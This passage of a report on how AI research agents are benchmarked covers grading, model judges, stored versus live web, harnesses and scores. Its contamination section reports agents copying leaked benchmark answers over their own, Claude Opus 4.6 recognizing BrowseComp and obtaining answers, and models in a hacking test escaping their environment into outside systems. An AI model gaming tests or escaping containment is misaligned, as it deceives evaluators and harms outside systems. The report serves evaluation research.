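| One wrong venue | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | no |
| A wrong venue in every row | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | no |
| One wrong date | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | no |
| Two missing concerts | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | no |

If the date is wrong, the grader can't match the row, so the answer loses five times as many cells as it would for a wrong venue. The choice of key column therefore affects the score.

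The best system in the original tests, a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3, got 5.1% of the tables completely right, with a cell F1 of 57.3. Ten people, each working alone on two questions with any tools they liked, got four of the 20 tables completely right, with a cell F1 of 82.4. The reference tables are large, averaging about 940 cells for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each cell right, and with independent errors, would complete a 940-cell table without a mistake only 39% of the time, and a 2,000-cell table 14% of the time.

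A single wrong cell in a reference table makes a perfect score impossible, so the share of perfect tables is a poor measure of progress on its own. It does show how often a user could rely on a table without checking it.

Newer systems do much better on cells. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), which coordinates several agents, reached a cell F1 of 80.3 and a row F1 of 56.5. On August 11, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cell F1, 84.0, in tests by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. OpenRouter describes the grading as strict because every cell in a table has to match, but it names the leader by cell F1, which gives partial credit.

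Formatting requirements can exclude some products from a benchmark. *WideSearch* originally planned to test commercial deep research tools, but these often returned a long report with several tables instead of the single table requested, so it tested the web browsing modes of ordinary chatbots instead.

### What model judges do

A program can compare numbers and dates, but it has trouble matching different names for the same thing. Most benchmarks use a model judge for this. GISA, a set of 373 questions, avoids the need for a judge by restricting answers to four fixed formats that a program can grade.

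DeepSearchQA's judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gets the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, and it marks each reference item as found or missing. It also lists any extra answers and briefly explains its decision. The instructions allow different wording but don't cover rounding or units, so the judge has to decide whether 8,300 matches 8,282.

NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher*, a guide to running the benchmark, defines precision as the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct and extra answers. Under this formula, an agent that lists both Burma and Myanmar may not lose any precision, because both names match an item on the reference list. But Gupta and colleagues wanted to test whether agents remove such duplicates.

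### How to test a judge

Researchers usually test an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. For *WideSearch*, experts marked the cells in one answer to each of the 200 questions. The automated grader's marks matched theirs 97.8% to 98.3% of the time, depending on which of four models served as the judge.

Agreement is high partly because of how the researchers built the benchmark. They had already compared automated and human scores for each question and revised the questions where the two were less than 95% similar. Disagreement on 2% of 940 cells is still about 19 cells. Errors on this scale hardly affect the cell F1, but one wrongly graded cell can make a perfect table fail. The effect on perfect tables is smaller if most of the disagreements are in bad tables.

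Java and colleagues made a looser comparison. They checked answers by hand, and the resulting scores closely matched the judge's. This is useful evidence, but a judge's errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a judge rejects two of the right answers and accepts two wrong ones. The score is still 60%, although four verdicts are wrong. Researchers should therefore report how many right answers a judge rejects and how many wrong answers it accepts.

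Wrong answers that look right are a particular problem with statistics. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, warn that a model checking answers about financial reports may accept a figure for the wrong year or one the agent has misinterpreted. Their checker scores each answer, but a high score alone wasn't a good reason to trust it. Simple rules that accepted answers with consistently high scores either let through more than 5% errors or accepted at most 1.3% of answers.

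Cho and Sun instead have experts check a sample of the answers the model accepts. They approve a rule only if the experts find so few errors that the result would be unlikely at an error rate of 5% or more. A benchmark's makers could test a judge the same way. If 5% of the accepted answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of *n* would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 59 answers. Finding no errors in 59 accepted answers would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. If the experts found one error, the same evidence would require a sample of 93. These numbers apply to a single judge with fixed instructions, and comparing several versions requires larger samples.

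People should also check a sample of the answers the judge rejected to see how many were right. It also helps to plant errors, such as changing "million" to "billion" or replacing a figure with the previous year's, and count how many the judge accepts.

### Judges that grade their own family

A judge may also favor answers from models made by the same company. In DeepSearchQA's first results, a Gemini model graded every system, and a Gemini agent came first. It led GPT-5 Pro by less than one percentage point in fully correct answers, and each figure had a margin of error of about three points, so even slight favoritism could have decided first place. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often their judge agreed with people. *WideSearch* has a similar problem because its default judge, GPT-4.1, graded o3, another OpenAI model.

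A reference answer limits the problem, since the judge compares the agent's answer with the reference instead of deciding which of two answers it prefers. But the judge still has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a rounded number is close enough or whether an item the agent mentioned in passing is part of its answer.

To check whether a judge model favors its own company's agents, researchers can grade the saved answers again with another company's model. If the new judge lowers every agent's score by about the same amount, there is no sign of favoritism. If the gap between the two companies' agents changes, the answers on which the judges disagree are worth reviewing.

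### What checking the cited source adds

A correct answer doesn't show where the agent got it, so WANDR, a benchmark that the AI search company Perplexity released in July 2026, fetches the cited pages again and checks each record against them. Perplexity also competes on the benchmark, so outside tests of its system would be more convincing than its own.

In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, a judge checks sources and gives one verdict on whether the cited source supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Its detailed instructions require it to keep details such as dates and denominators, and forbid it from using a second source to make up for a bad citation. For example, if an agent correctly says that Estonia's measles coverage was 85% but cites Knoema's page, which has 89%, a grader that checked only the agent's number would miss the wrong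 citation.

Source checks also reject some correct answers. The cited page may have changed since the agent read it, which is likely when an agency revises its figures, or it may be behind a paywall or block automated visits. *CompareDR* doesn't count a failure to retrieve a page as evidence against a claim, but a grader that credits only supported records would still reject the answer.

Derived numbers are harder to check because they don't appear on any page. *CompareDR*'s judge may combine several sources, but it can't fill in missing steps, so an agent that calculates a growth rate has to cite both of the figures it used. The judge also can't rely on a PDF table alone for an exact calculation unless someone has verified that the software read the table correctly. This can be a problem for older statistics, many of which are available only in PDFs. Some benchmarks are even stricter about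 sources. EconWebArena, for example, requires the agent to use a particular web domain.

The checker also makes mistakes. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested a system that finds evidence for a claim and decides whether the evidence supports it. The system was right on 95.2% of claims about Wikipedia articles but 87.3% of scientific claims. At the lower rate, it would misjudge two or three records in a list of 20. The test treated false claims and claims without enough evidence as one category, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the system can tell them apart.

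Even a perfect source check measures only precision. It can confirm that every satellite on a list was damaged in a collision, but not that the list includes every damaged satellite. Checking for missing items requires a reference list, and a user without one depends on the agent to warn that the list may be incomplete. In MExAS, a benchmark from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an F1 of 64.4%, and some agents rarely gave such a warning. F1 doesn't credit these warnings, but a grader could score them separately by asking the agent whether its list is complete and comparing the reply with the reference list.

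## Running the test on a live or stored web

Once the questions, answers and grading rules are ready, the testers have to decide what the agents may search. On the live web, agents deal with the same search engines, dead links and paywalls as any user. But pages change, as when WHO and UNICEF revised Estonia's measles figure, so two runs a few months apart aren't quite the same test. A question can also become easier if someone publishes a page that has already added up the figures.

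A stored web is a fixed collection of saved pages that agents search instead of the live internet. Every agent gets the same pages, and testers can repeat the run later. But agents can find only what somebody saved.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested the effect of missing pages by removing every document that supported the correct answers from a stored web, leaving irrelevant pages and pages that only looked useful. Six models had four tries at each question. On average, they answered 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once without any tools, but only 6.2% when they searched the depleted collection. An agent searching a stored web with gaps may therefore do worse than if it hadn't searched at all, and its low score would look like a failure of the agent.

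### How RetroSearch works

Bosse and colleagues built a stored web called RetroSearch for Deep Research Bench. They gathered the pages for each task in two phases:

1. A program searched for background on the topic, used the results to write more specific searches, and repeated the process. For a task about cybersecurity incidents, it branched out into ransomware attacks, data breaches, annual reports and estimates of financial damage.
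2. A commercial service downloaded the pages that these searches found. The program saved the original code of each page and a simplified text version for the agents to read.

Deep Research Bench deliberately didn't use an agent to choose which pages to save, because an agent might have saved mainly the pages that similar agents would look for. The median Find Number task has 15,284 saved pages, with a range of about 5,000 to 39,000. Derive Number tasks have a median of 17,042, and tasks that ask for a list or a table have about 15,000 to 16,000. Tasks that involve gathering evidence have the largest collections, with a median of 110,946.

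When an agent enters a search, RetroSearch does the following:

1. It sends the search to the live Google engine.
2. It looks for a saved copy of each result in its own database and in other archives, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
3. It removes results that have no saved copy.
4. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a new preview of each remaining page from the start of the saved text.
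5. The agent receives the results in Google's usual format.

The new previews are necessary because Google's own might quote a more recent version of the page. Google still decides the order of the results, however, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that this order could give agents hints based on present-day information, though they assume the effect is small. Relying on Google's live results will probably also make old runs harder to repeat, since Google will return more and more pages that RetroSearch never saved.

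Stored pages also become outdated as new models are released, because a newer model may have memorized revised figures that agencies published after the pages were saved. Bosse and colleagues expect to replace their snapshots periodically and rerun every model.

### Live and stored scores compared

Bosse and colleagues ran 11 agents on both the live and the stored web, with two runs per task. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between scores are more interesting than the scores themselves.

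| Model | Live web | Stored web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
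| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 agents scored lower on the stored web, and the average fell from 0.39 to 0.35. With only 89 tasks, a gap of a few points for one agent could easily be chance. The pattern across all the agents is a little stronger as evidence. If the two settings were equally hard, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would happen about 7% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because it assumes the agents' results are independent, and they all had the same tasks and saved pages.

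Scores were most likely lower because some useful pages were missing. Bosse and colleagues also warn that a stored web can make the test too easy. It is simple to save the pages that lead to the right answer, but hard to predict all the misleading ones an agent might come across.

The order of the agents changed less than their scores. The rank correlation between the live and stored scores is about 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports using RetroSearch to tell strong agents from weak ones, but not to separate close competitors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth on the live web and tied for first on the stored one.

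### Separating the model from the search tool

A low score could mean that the model reasoned badly or that the search tool never found the right page. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, separates these causes by using a fixed set of documents and letting testers change either the model or the search tool.

BrowseComp-Plus is built from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The researchers gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for better ones. To add distracting pages, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and saved the Google results. The final collection has 100,195 documents and 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question.

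The next table shows the percentage of questions that five models answered correctly in 2025. Keyword search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Search by meaning used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists.

| Model | No search | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
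| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |

A better search tool helped every model and changed their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 percentage points with keyword search but lost by 7.5 points with search by meaning. A ranking of models may therefore hold only for the search tool used in the test.

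When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures with a search tool must have come from not getting the right text. Each search returned only the first 512 tokens (very roughly 400 words) of five documents. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The 830 questions are probably easier than the full set. Chen and colleagues dropped 124 for which o3 couldn't supply evidence even when given the answer, 137 because a page wouldn't download, and 175 after human review. The collection also mostly leaves out interactive pages and PDFs that software hasn't converted to text, a serious gap for anyone interested in statistics. GPT-5 got 59.9% with Google Search, about ten points less than with the better tool on the stored pages, so a stored web isn't always harder than the live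 one.

Later search tools have raised scores a lot. *AgentIR* (2026) introduced one that uses the agent's reasoning as well as its query. The same agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 34.0% with keyword search, 48.7% with a smaller Qwen tool and 66.3% with AgentIR. It made 26 searches per question with AgentIR, compared with 33 with keyword search.

The benchmark's results table, hosted by the software project Tevatron, lists further scores up to February 2026. GPT-5 reached 74.1% in October 2025 with a search tool from the company Mixedbread. In December, another group got 78.4% with the same model and search tool, but its agent made 45 searches per question instead of 21. The smaller GPT-5-mini reached 80.0% in a system called openJiuwen. The table's harness column is empty, so readers can't tell why the scores differ. These scores aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones, since GPT-5's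 70.1% becomes 71.7% when a different judge grades the same answers.

### How much the harness alone changes a score

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus with the Qwen search tool, and it got 69.0% right. Then they replaced the tool with ordinary terminal commands, so the agent could search the files for exact words, combine conditions and read the lines around a match. Its score rose to 80.0%, and the estimated cost of the whole run fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

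The 11-point gain is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and o3 in the table above. It came mainly from the agent making better use of the relevant documents it found, and less from finding more of them. This method doesn't work on the live web, though, because all the files must be on a computer the agent can search.

In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared three harnesses while keeping the model and documents fixed. The harness they designed searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens but shows the agent only the most relevant tenth or so of each one. The agent can request more of the surrounding text, and the harness doesn't repeat snippets it has already shown. It had the highest accuracy with all three models on all three benchmarks, one of which has 553 million documents. Because they were testing their own design, an independent comparison would be useful.

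Using several agents can also raise scores. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model scored 74.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 82.1% as a team of agents. Part of that gain may come from the team doing more work on each question.

### What testers should fix and report

Few publications give enough detail to explain such differences. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, reviewed 41 documents about AI evaluations and found that 13% reported how much effort the testers allowed the model, such as its number of attempts. This share is uncertain because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

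These are the main settings that a report should include:

| Setting | What to state | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | The engine, the number of results and the length of each | GPT-5 scored 55.9% or 70.1% on the same documents |
| Page reader | Whether the agent can open full pages, PDFs and spreadsheets | Claude's web search apparently couldn't read PDFs when Bosse and colleagues tested it |
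| Calculation | Whether the agent can run code | Joining three World Bank tables by reading them invites mistakes |
| Limits | Steps, time, cost and the model's reasoning effort | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 25.5% at low effort and 44.1% at high effort on BrowseComp-Plus |
| Attempts | The number and how the testers combined them | The gain from repeated attempts in DeepSearchQA is hard to interpret without this |
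| Date | The days of the run and, for a stored web, the date of the pages | Agencies revise statistics |
| Blocked sites | The full list | Some tasks have their answers on a public page |

A report of benchmark scores should also include the instructions given to the agent. Bosse and colleagues' short prompts didn't push agents to give the best possible answer. But Epoch AI, which republishes the scores on its *DeepResearchBench* page, says the models are told to be as comprehensive as possible. The instructions may have changed since 2025, or one description may be imprecise. Either way, someone trying to reproduce a score wouldn't know which instructions to use.

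Testers should also say how they treated failed runs. Bosse and colleagues retried answers in an invalid format at least ten times before scoring them zero. A tester who allowed fewer retries would report lower scores for the same agent.

### How answers leak during a test

An agent tested on the live web may find the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research. Benchmark makers often publish their questions and answers on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub so that others can use them. People then copy the files, quote examples in papers and discuss them on blogs and forums. Restricting access to the original doesn't prevent this, because anyone with access can upload an open copy.

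In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and checked which pages the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, found that it differed from the posted one, and gave the posted one instead.

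Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the leaked questions, since those questions might just be easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leaks raised the overall score by about half a point (3.4% of 15), which could still change the order of two agents with close scores. That estimate covers only one website. Scores also fell when the researchers excluded pages published after the benchmark, which suggests that other copies or discussions helped the agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, so the effect depends on the search tool.

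Agents can find leaked answers to older benchmarks far more often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents on six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, which dates from 2022, an agent found pages containing both the question and its answer in nearly a quarter of cases. Gemini Deep Research opened such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another old set.

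Wang and colleagues also say that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for this figure is weak. It seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the 77 questions where its search results showed no sign of a benchmark, but those 77 may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could have raised its score by at most two points.

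Leaks can be hard to define in web research because finding a page with the answer is often the task. Angulo and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent got its score by some means other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, reading the US obesity rate in an official report is a leak if the test measures whether the agent can calculate the rate from survey data, but not if it measures whether the agent can find statistics.

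### What the defenses stop

Benchmark makers have several ways to protect their answers, and each leaves something open.

| Defense | How it helps | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted release | Search engines and web crawlers can't read the official file | Someone who has unlocked the file can post a readable copy |
| Marker string | Developers can remove any page that contains the benchmark's unique string from their training data | Copies may lack the string, developers may not filter for it, and agents can still open the page during a test |
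| Blocklist | The harness refuses to open listed sites | Agents can find copies on other sites |
| Private question set | The questions and answers aren't on the web | The facts behind them may be, and outsiders can't check the answers |
| Stored web | Agents can open only saved pages | Models may answer from memory, and the collection may include a leaked page |

Private question sets are only a partial solution. Angulo and colleagues point out that even if a model has never seen a question, it may have learned the answer from the documents the question's author used. It may also have learned how such questions usually work. Testers who run a private set through a company's model also send the questions to that company.

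Cutting off the live internet stops an agent from looking up the answers only if the agent can't get around the block. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into outside systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, so the incident is little evidence of how often this might happen.

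In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained answers to the test, according to an incident record from the OECD (2026). Anthropic flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. These included cases where the model hadn't recognized the test. Anthropic then extended the blocklist and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266.

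The effect on the score was tiny, but Anthropic's original checks had missed these cases. Benchmark developers can't promise that answers won't leak, because leaks depend on what the agent does in each run. Whoever runs the test should search the logs for the benchmark's name, its questions and pages that contain its answers. They should then rerun any affected questions with those pages blocked, as Anthropic did, and publish both scores.

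## What agents score and where they go wrong

The leading agents now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly, even though OpenAI built the test in 2025 from questions that its early research agent couldn't solve. Agents have scored much lower on tests that require them to operate official websites, reconcile sources or work out a figure. But most of the detailed evidence on those tasks comes from models that newer ones outperform.

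### Scores in late 2026

The newest widely circulated BrowseComp scores are from July 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The table combines scores that R&D World (2026) took from the developers' documents in June with later scores from a guide by Tosea, a software company. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the same score for Opus 5 as the table.

| Model | One agent (%) | Team of agents (%) |
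|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | not listed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

BrowseComp no longer separates the best models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by about five questions out of 1,266, which is well within the margin of about 1.6 points either way that chance gives each score. Using a team of agents instead of one raised Mythos 5's score by 5.3 points, so the harness now matters more than the choice between the top two models. Newer models can also answer many BrowseComp questions from memory, so a score of 90% overstates how many answers the agent had to search for.

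DeepSearchQA has the same problem, with leading F1 scores above 90 out of 100. A new release also isn't always better at research. The technology site All Things How lists DeepSearchQA scores of 91.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for its successor, Opus 4.7. On BrowseComp, the score fell further, from 83.7% to 79.3%, a drop too large to be chance. Yet Opus 4.7 was clearly better at fixing real software, scoring 87.6% on one test, up from 80.8%. Its research scores may have fallen because it was much worse at finding passages in very long texts, which agents need to do after reading dozens of pages.

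Much of the public evidence on the newest models is about other kinds of work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a comparison with rival models in coding, business automation, cybersecurity and protein design. *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the two models scored 73.3% and 71.9% on 200 visual office tasks. Google rightly treats that gap as noise, since each score has a margin of error of about six points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in browsing, but none of this evidence measures how well the newest models find and combine statistics.

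Agents still have room to improve on other tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an F1 of 64.4% on MExAS in November 2026, and no model got more than about a third of the points in the first tests on DeepWeb-Bench in May.

### Getting one number from an official website

*EconWebArena* tests whether an agent can get a single number from a particular official or financial website. Its 360 tasks cover 82 sites, including those of Eurostat, the New York Stock Exchange and the US Energy Information Administration. One task is to find the average price of regular gasoline in California in the week of March 24, 2025, which was $4.418 a gallon.

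Four language models drafted 50 tasks each for the benchmark. Two researchers then removed tasks that were vague or redundant, and any that required a subscription or a site in another language. For each of the remaining 120, they found the page with the answer and recorded the value. They also made two variants of each task by changing details such as the country, the period or the indicator.

To pass, an answer must contain the exact reference value and a link to the required domain. An agent that finds the right gasoline price on a news site therefore fails. But the value can appear anywhere in the answer, so an agent that lists several prices could pass if one of them is correct.

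The agents controlled a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. At each step, they received a screenshot and a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements. They had one try at each task, with a limit of 30 steps. The table shows their success rates in late May 2025, with the number of tasks in parentheses.

| Solver | All (360) | Government (138) | Markets (60) | Banking (60) | Labor (24) |
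|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 57.2% | 48.3% | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.6% | 47.1% | 41.7% | 38.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.9% | 45.7% | 35.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 28.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.9% | 35.5% | 33.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.9% | 26.1% | 15.0% | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| People | 93.3% | 91.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 91.7% |

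The human participants were the researchers, each working on tasks they hadn't seen before. They knew how the benchmark worked, so other people might score a little lower, but that wouldn't explain a 46-point gap. The labor results are less reliable than the rest because the 24 tasks are variants of only eight, so one or two hard-to-use websites could account for most of the failures.

The researchers examined the 64 original tasks that o4-mini failed, leaving out the variants:

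| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The site blocked the agent or didn't load | 16 | 25.0% |
| The agent reached the right page but didn't extract the right value | 16 | 25.0% |
| The agent couldn't find the right page | 15 | 23.4% |
| The agent couldn't read a chart or diagram | 9 | 14.1% |
| The agent couldn't operate a menu, filter or form | 8 | 12.5% |

In 39 of the 64 failures (61%), the agent couldn't access a site, got lost or couldn't work the controls. Most failures therefore came from trouble reaching the number rather than understanding it. The 16 access failures aren't really research mistakes, and excluding those tasks from the original 120 would raise o4-mini's success rate from 47% to 54%.

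An agent's score also depends on how it sees the page. When o4-mini read the page's raw code instead of the text outline, its score fell from 46.9% to 36.7%. When asked to write a plan, it scored 49.4% rather than 46.9%, but the difference is only nine tasks in a single run and may be chance.

These scores are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a run with current models. A new run would probably give much higher scores, because models have become far better at operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Anyone rerunning *EconWebArena* would first need to recheck the reference answers, because the agents use live sites and agencies revise their figures.

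WebDS, a 2025 benchmark of 870 tasks on 29 websites, requires agents to both find data and analyze it. Browser Use, an agent that completed about 80% of the tasks on an easier web benchmark, completed only about 15% of these in 2025.

On Deep Research Bench, the best agent, running on o3, averaged 0.51 on the live web. Bosse and colleagues estimated that a perfect agent would score about 0.8, because some tasks and grading rules were ambiguous, so the o3 agent was about 0.3 short of the achievable maximum. The average covers all eight types of task, so it doesn't show how well agents find or derive numbers.

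### Filling in a table of 64 answers

DeepWeb-Bench is closer to what a financial analyst does. Each of its 100 tasks is a grid with eight rows, usually companies in one industry, and eight columns, each with a question about all of them. An agent that researches Chinese carmakers, for example, has to work out each company's gross profit per car and its exposure to EU tariffs. The benchmark has 6,400 cells in total, and every grid has the same mix of questions:

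| Family | Columns | What the agent has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 | A figure that a primary document states |
| Derivation | 4 | A figure calculated from several published ones |
| Reasoning | 2 | A figure for a hypothetical case or a projection |
| Calibration | 1 | A figure on which sources conflict, or that no authoritative source supports |

For some cells, the right answer is that the figure isn't available. An agent gets full marks for reporting this and explaining why, and none for giving a precise number.

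Xie and colleagues also grade the sources behind each reference answer. Company filings, official disclosures and final regulations get the top grade, followed by research with a published method and formal datasets. Reputable news media and brokers' research come third, and informal or unverified pages come last. A label on each answer shows whether its sources agree, disagree or provide only one independent figure. The grades and labels make it much easier for an outsider to check a disputed answer.

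The agents had only three tools, which let them search the web, read pages and open PDFs. They could use the tools 200 times and had 30 minutes for each grid. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex software, and the other eight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. These are their scores, in percent:

| Model | Overall | Retrieval | Derivation | Calibration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.37 | 37.84 | 32.55 | 34.16 | 32.38 |
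| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.84 | 36.52 | 30.97 | 31.14 | 31.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.68 | 32.89 | 27.73 | 29.77 | 27.94 |
| GLM 5.1 | 28.18 | 34.19 | 27.06 | 29.56 | 26.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.97 | 33.80 | 26.87 | 28.89 | 26.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.73 | 33.72 | 26.77 | 28.39 | 26.37 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 26.54 | 32.25 | 25.34 | 27.00 | 25.84 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 24.06 | 28.56 | 22.94 | 24.69 | 23.70 |
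| Kimi K2.6 | 16.79 | 26.21 | 15.36 | 16.39 | 15.13 |
| Average | 27.17 | 32.83 | 26.10 | 27.73 | 26.19 |

Models also differed in which industries they handled well. The average rank correlation between two models' results across the 100 grids was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the grids had the same order of difficulty for both. On the grids where results differed most between models, a model near the top of the overall ranking could come near the bottom. The overall score is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing an agent for one industry.

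### Why the scores are so low

The mix of questions explains very little of the low scores, even though only one column in eight is a plain lookup. If all four question families counted equally, the average would rise only from 27.2% to 28.2%. Even a benchmark made entirely of the retrieval questions would average 32.8%.

The scoring probably explains more. An answer needs both a value within the tolerance and a derivation to get full marks, but a "marginally relevant attempt" still gets a quarter of the marks. An agent that made such an attempt in every cell would score 25%, close to the average of the nine models. An agent that got a quarter of the cells exactly right and left the rest blank would get the same score, although it would be far more useful.

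The time limit is harder to assess. Agents have 30 minutes to fill 64 cells, or 28 seconds per cell, and any cell left empty scores zero. The limit of 200 tool uses looks more generous, because the reference answers for a grid cite only 22 different pages on average. The nine models averaged 83% on the easiest grid, about luxury goods, so 30 minutes was enough there. They averaged under 15% on the grid about companies that invest in mortgages, whose financial reports don't follow a standard format. Time may have run out more often on grids like that one.

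DeepWeb-Bench's 30-minute limit could hurt slower models more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averages 44.1 minutes per task at its highest effort setting. Those are different tasks, but a DeepWeb-Bench score for Fable 5.2 under the 30-minute limit might partly reflect its speed. Testers could check this by also giving each model an hour on a sample of the grids and reporting how many cells it left empty under each limit.

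The models may also have scored lower because they had no tool for running code. Derived figures took 2.8 steps on average to calculate, and the models had to do the arithmetic themselves. An agent with Python would make fewer arithmetic errors, although it could still choose the wrong formula.

### Is finding the source the problem?

Xie and colleagues conclude that most failures have causes other than not finding a source. Two people classified 500 failed cells and attributed only 12% to 14% of them to a "retrieval gap", meaning that the agent hadn't found a publicly available authoritative source. The table shows their results for the four best models and for the other five. The last column is a hypothetical calculation explained below.

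| Failure | Four best models | Other five models | Other five with fewer invented figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented precision | 22% | 38% | 22% |
| Incomplete derivation | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Silent choice of source | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Scope drift | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| Retrieval gap | 14% | 12% | 15% |

Invented precision means giving an exact figure when the right answer is a range or "not available". In an incomplete derivation, the agent has the right inputs but combines them wrongly. The other two labels presumably refer to picking one of several conflicting sources without saying so, and to answering a slightly different question.

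Incomplete derivation and invented precision together account for 53% of failures for the best models and 62% for the others. Xie and colleagues' figure of over 70% for derivation and calibration failures is true only if it also counts cases where an agent chose a source without saying so.

The mix of questions hardly affects the overall score, but it does affect which kinds of failure occur. A benchmark of plain lookups would have no failed derivations, so retrieval gaps would make up a much larger share of its failures. The figure of 12% to 14% therefore can't be generalized beyond these grids. The labels also have no category for running out of time, so it is unclear how the two people would have classified a cell that the agent never reached.

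The models lost two-thirds of the available points in the retrieval column, where a primary document states the answer, which is another reason for caution. If they usually found an authoritative source, many of them must have failed at a later step, such as choosing the right figure from a long filing. Only a failure to find the right document counts as a retrieval gap.

*EconWebArena* suggests almost the opposite, since most of o4-mini's failures there came before it could read the number. Differences between the tests could explain this. The EconWebArena agents had to click through one named website, while the DeepWeb-Bench agents could open PDFs directly and use any page with the data. The DeepWeb-Bench models were also about a year newer. Failures probably shift from reaching the data to interpreting it as search tools and models improve, but these two tests are too different to prove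 it.

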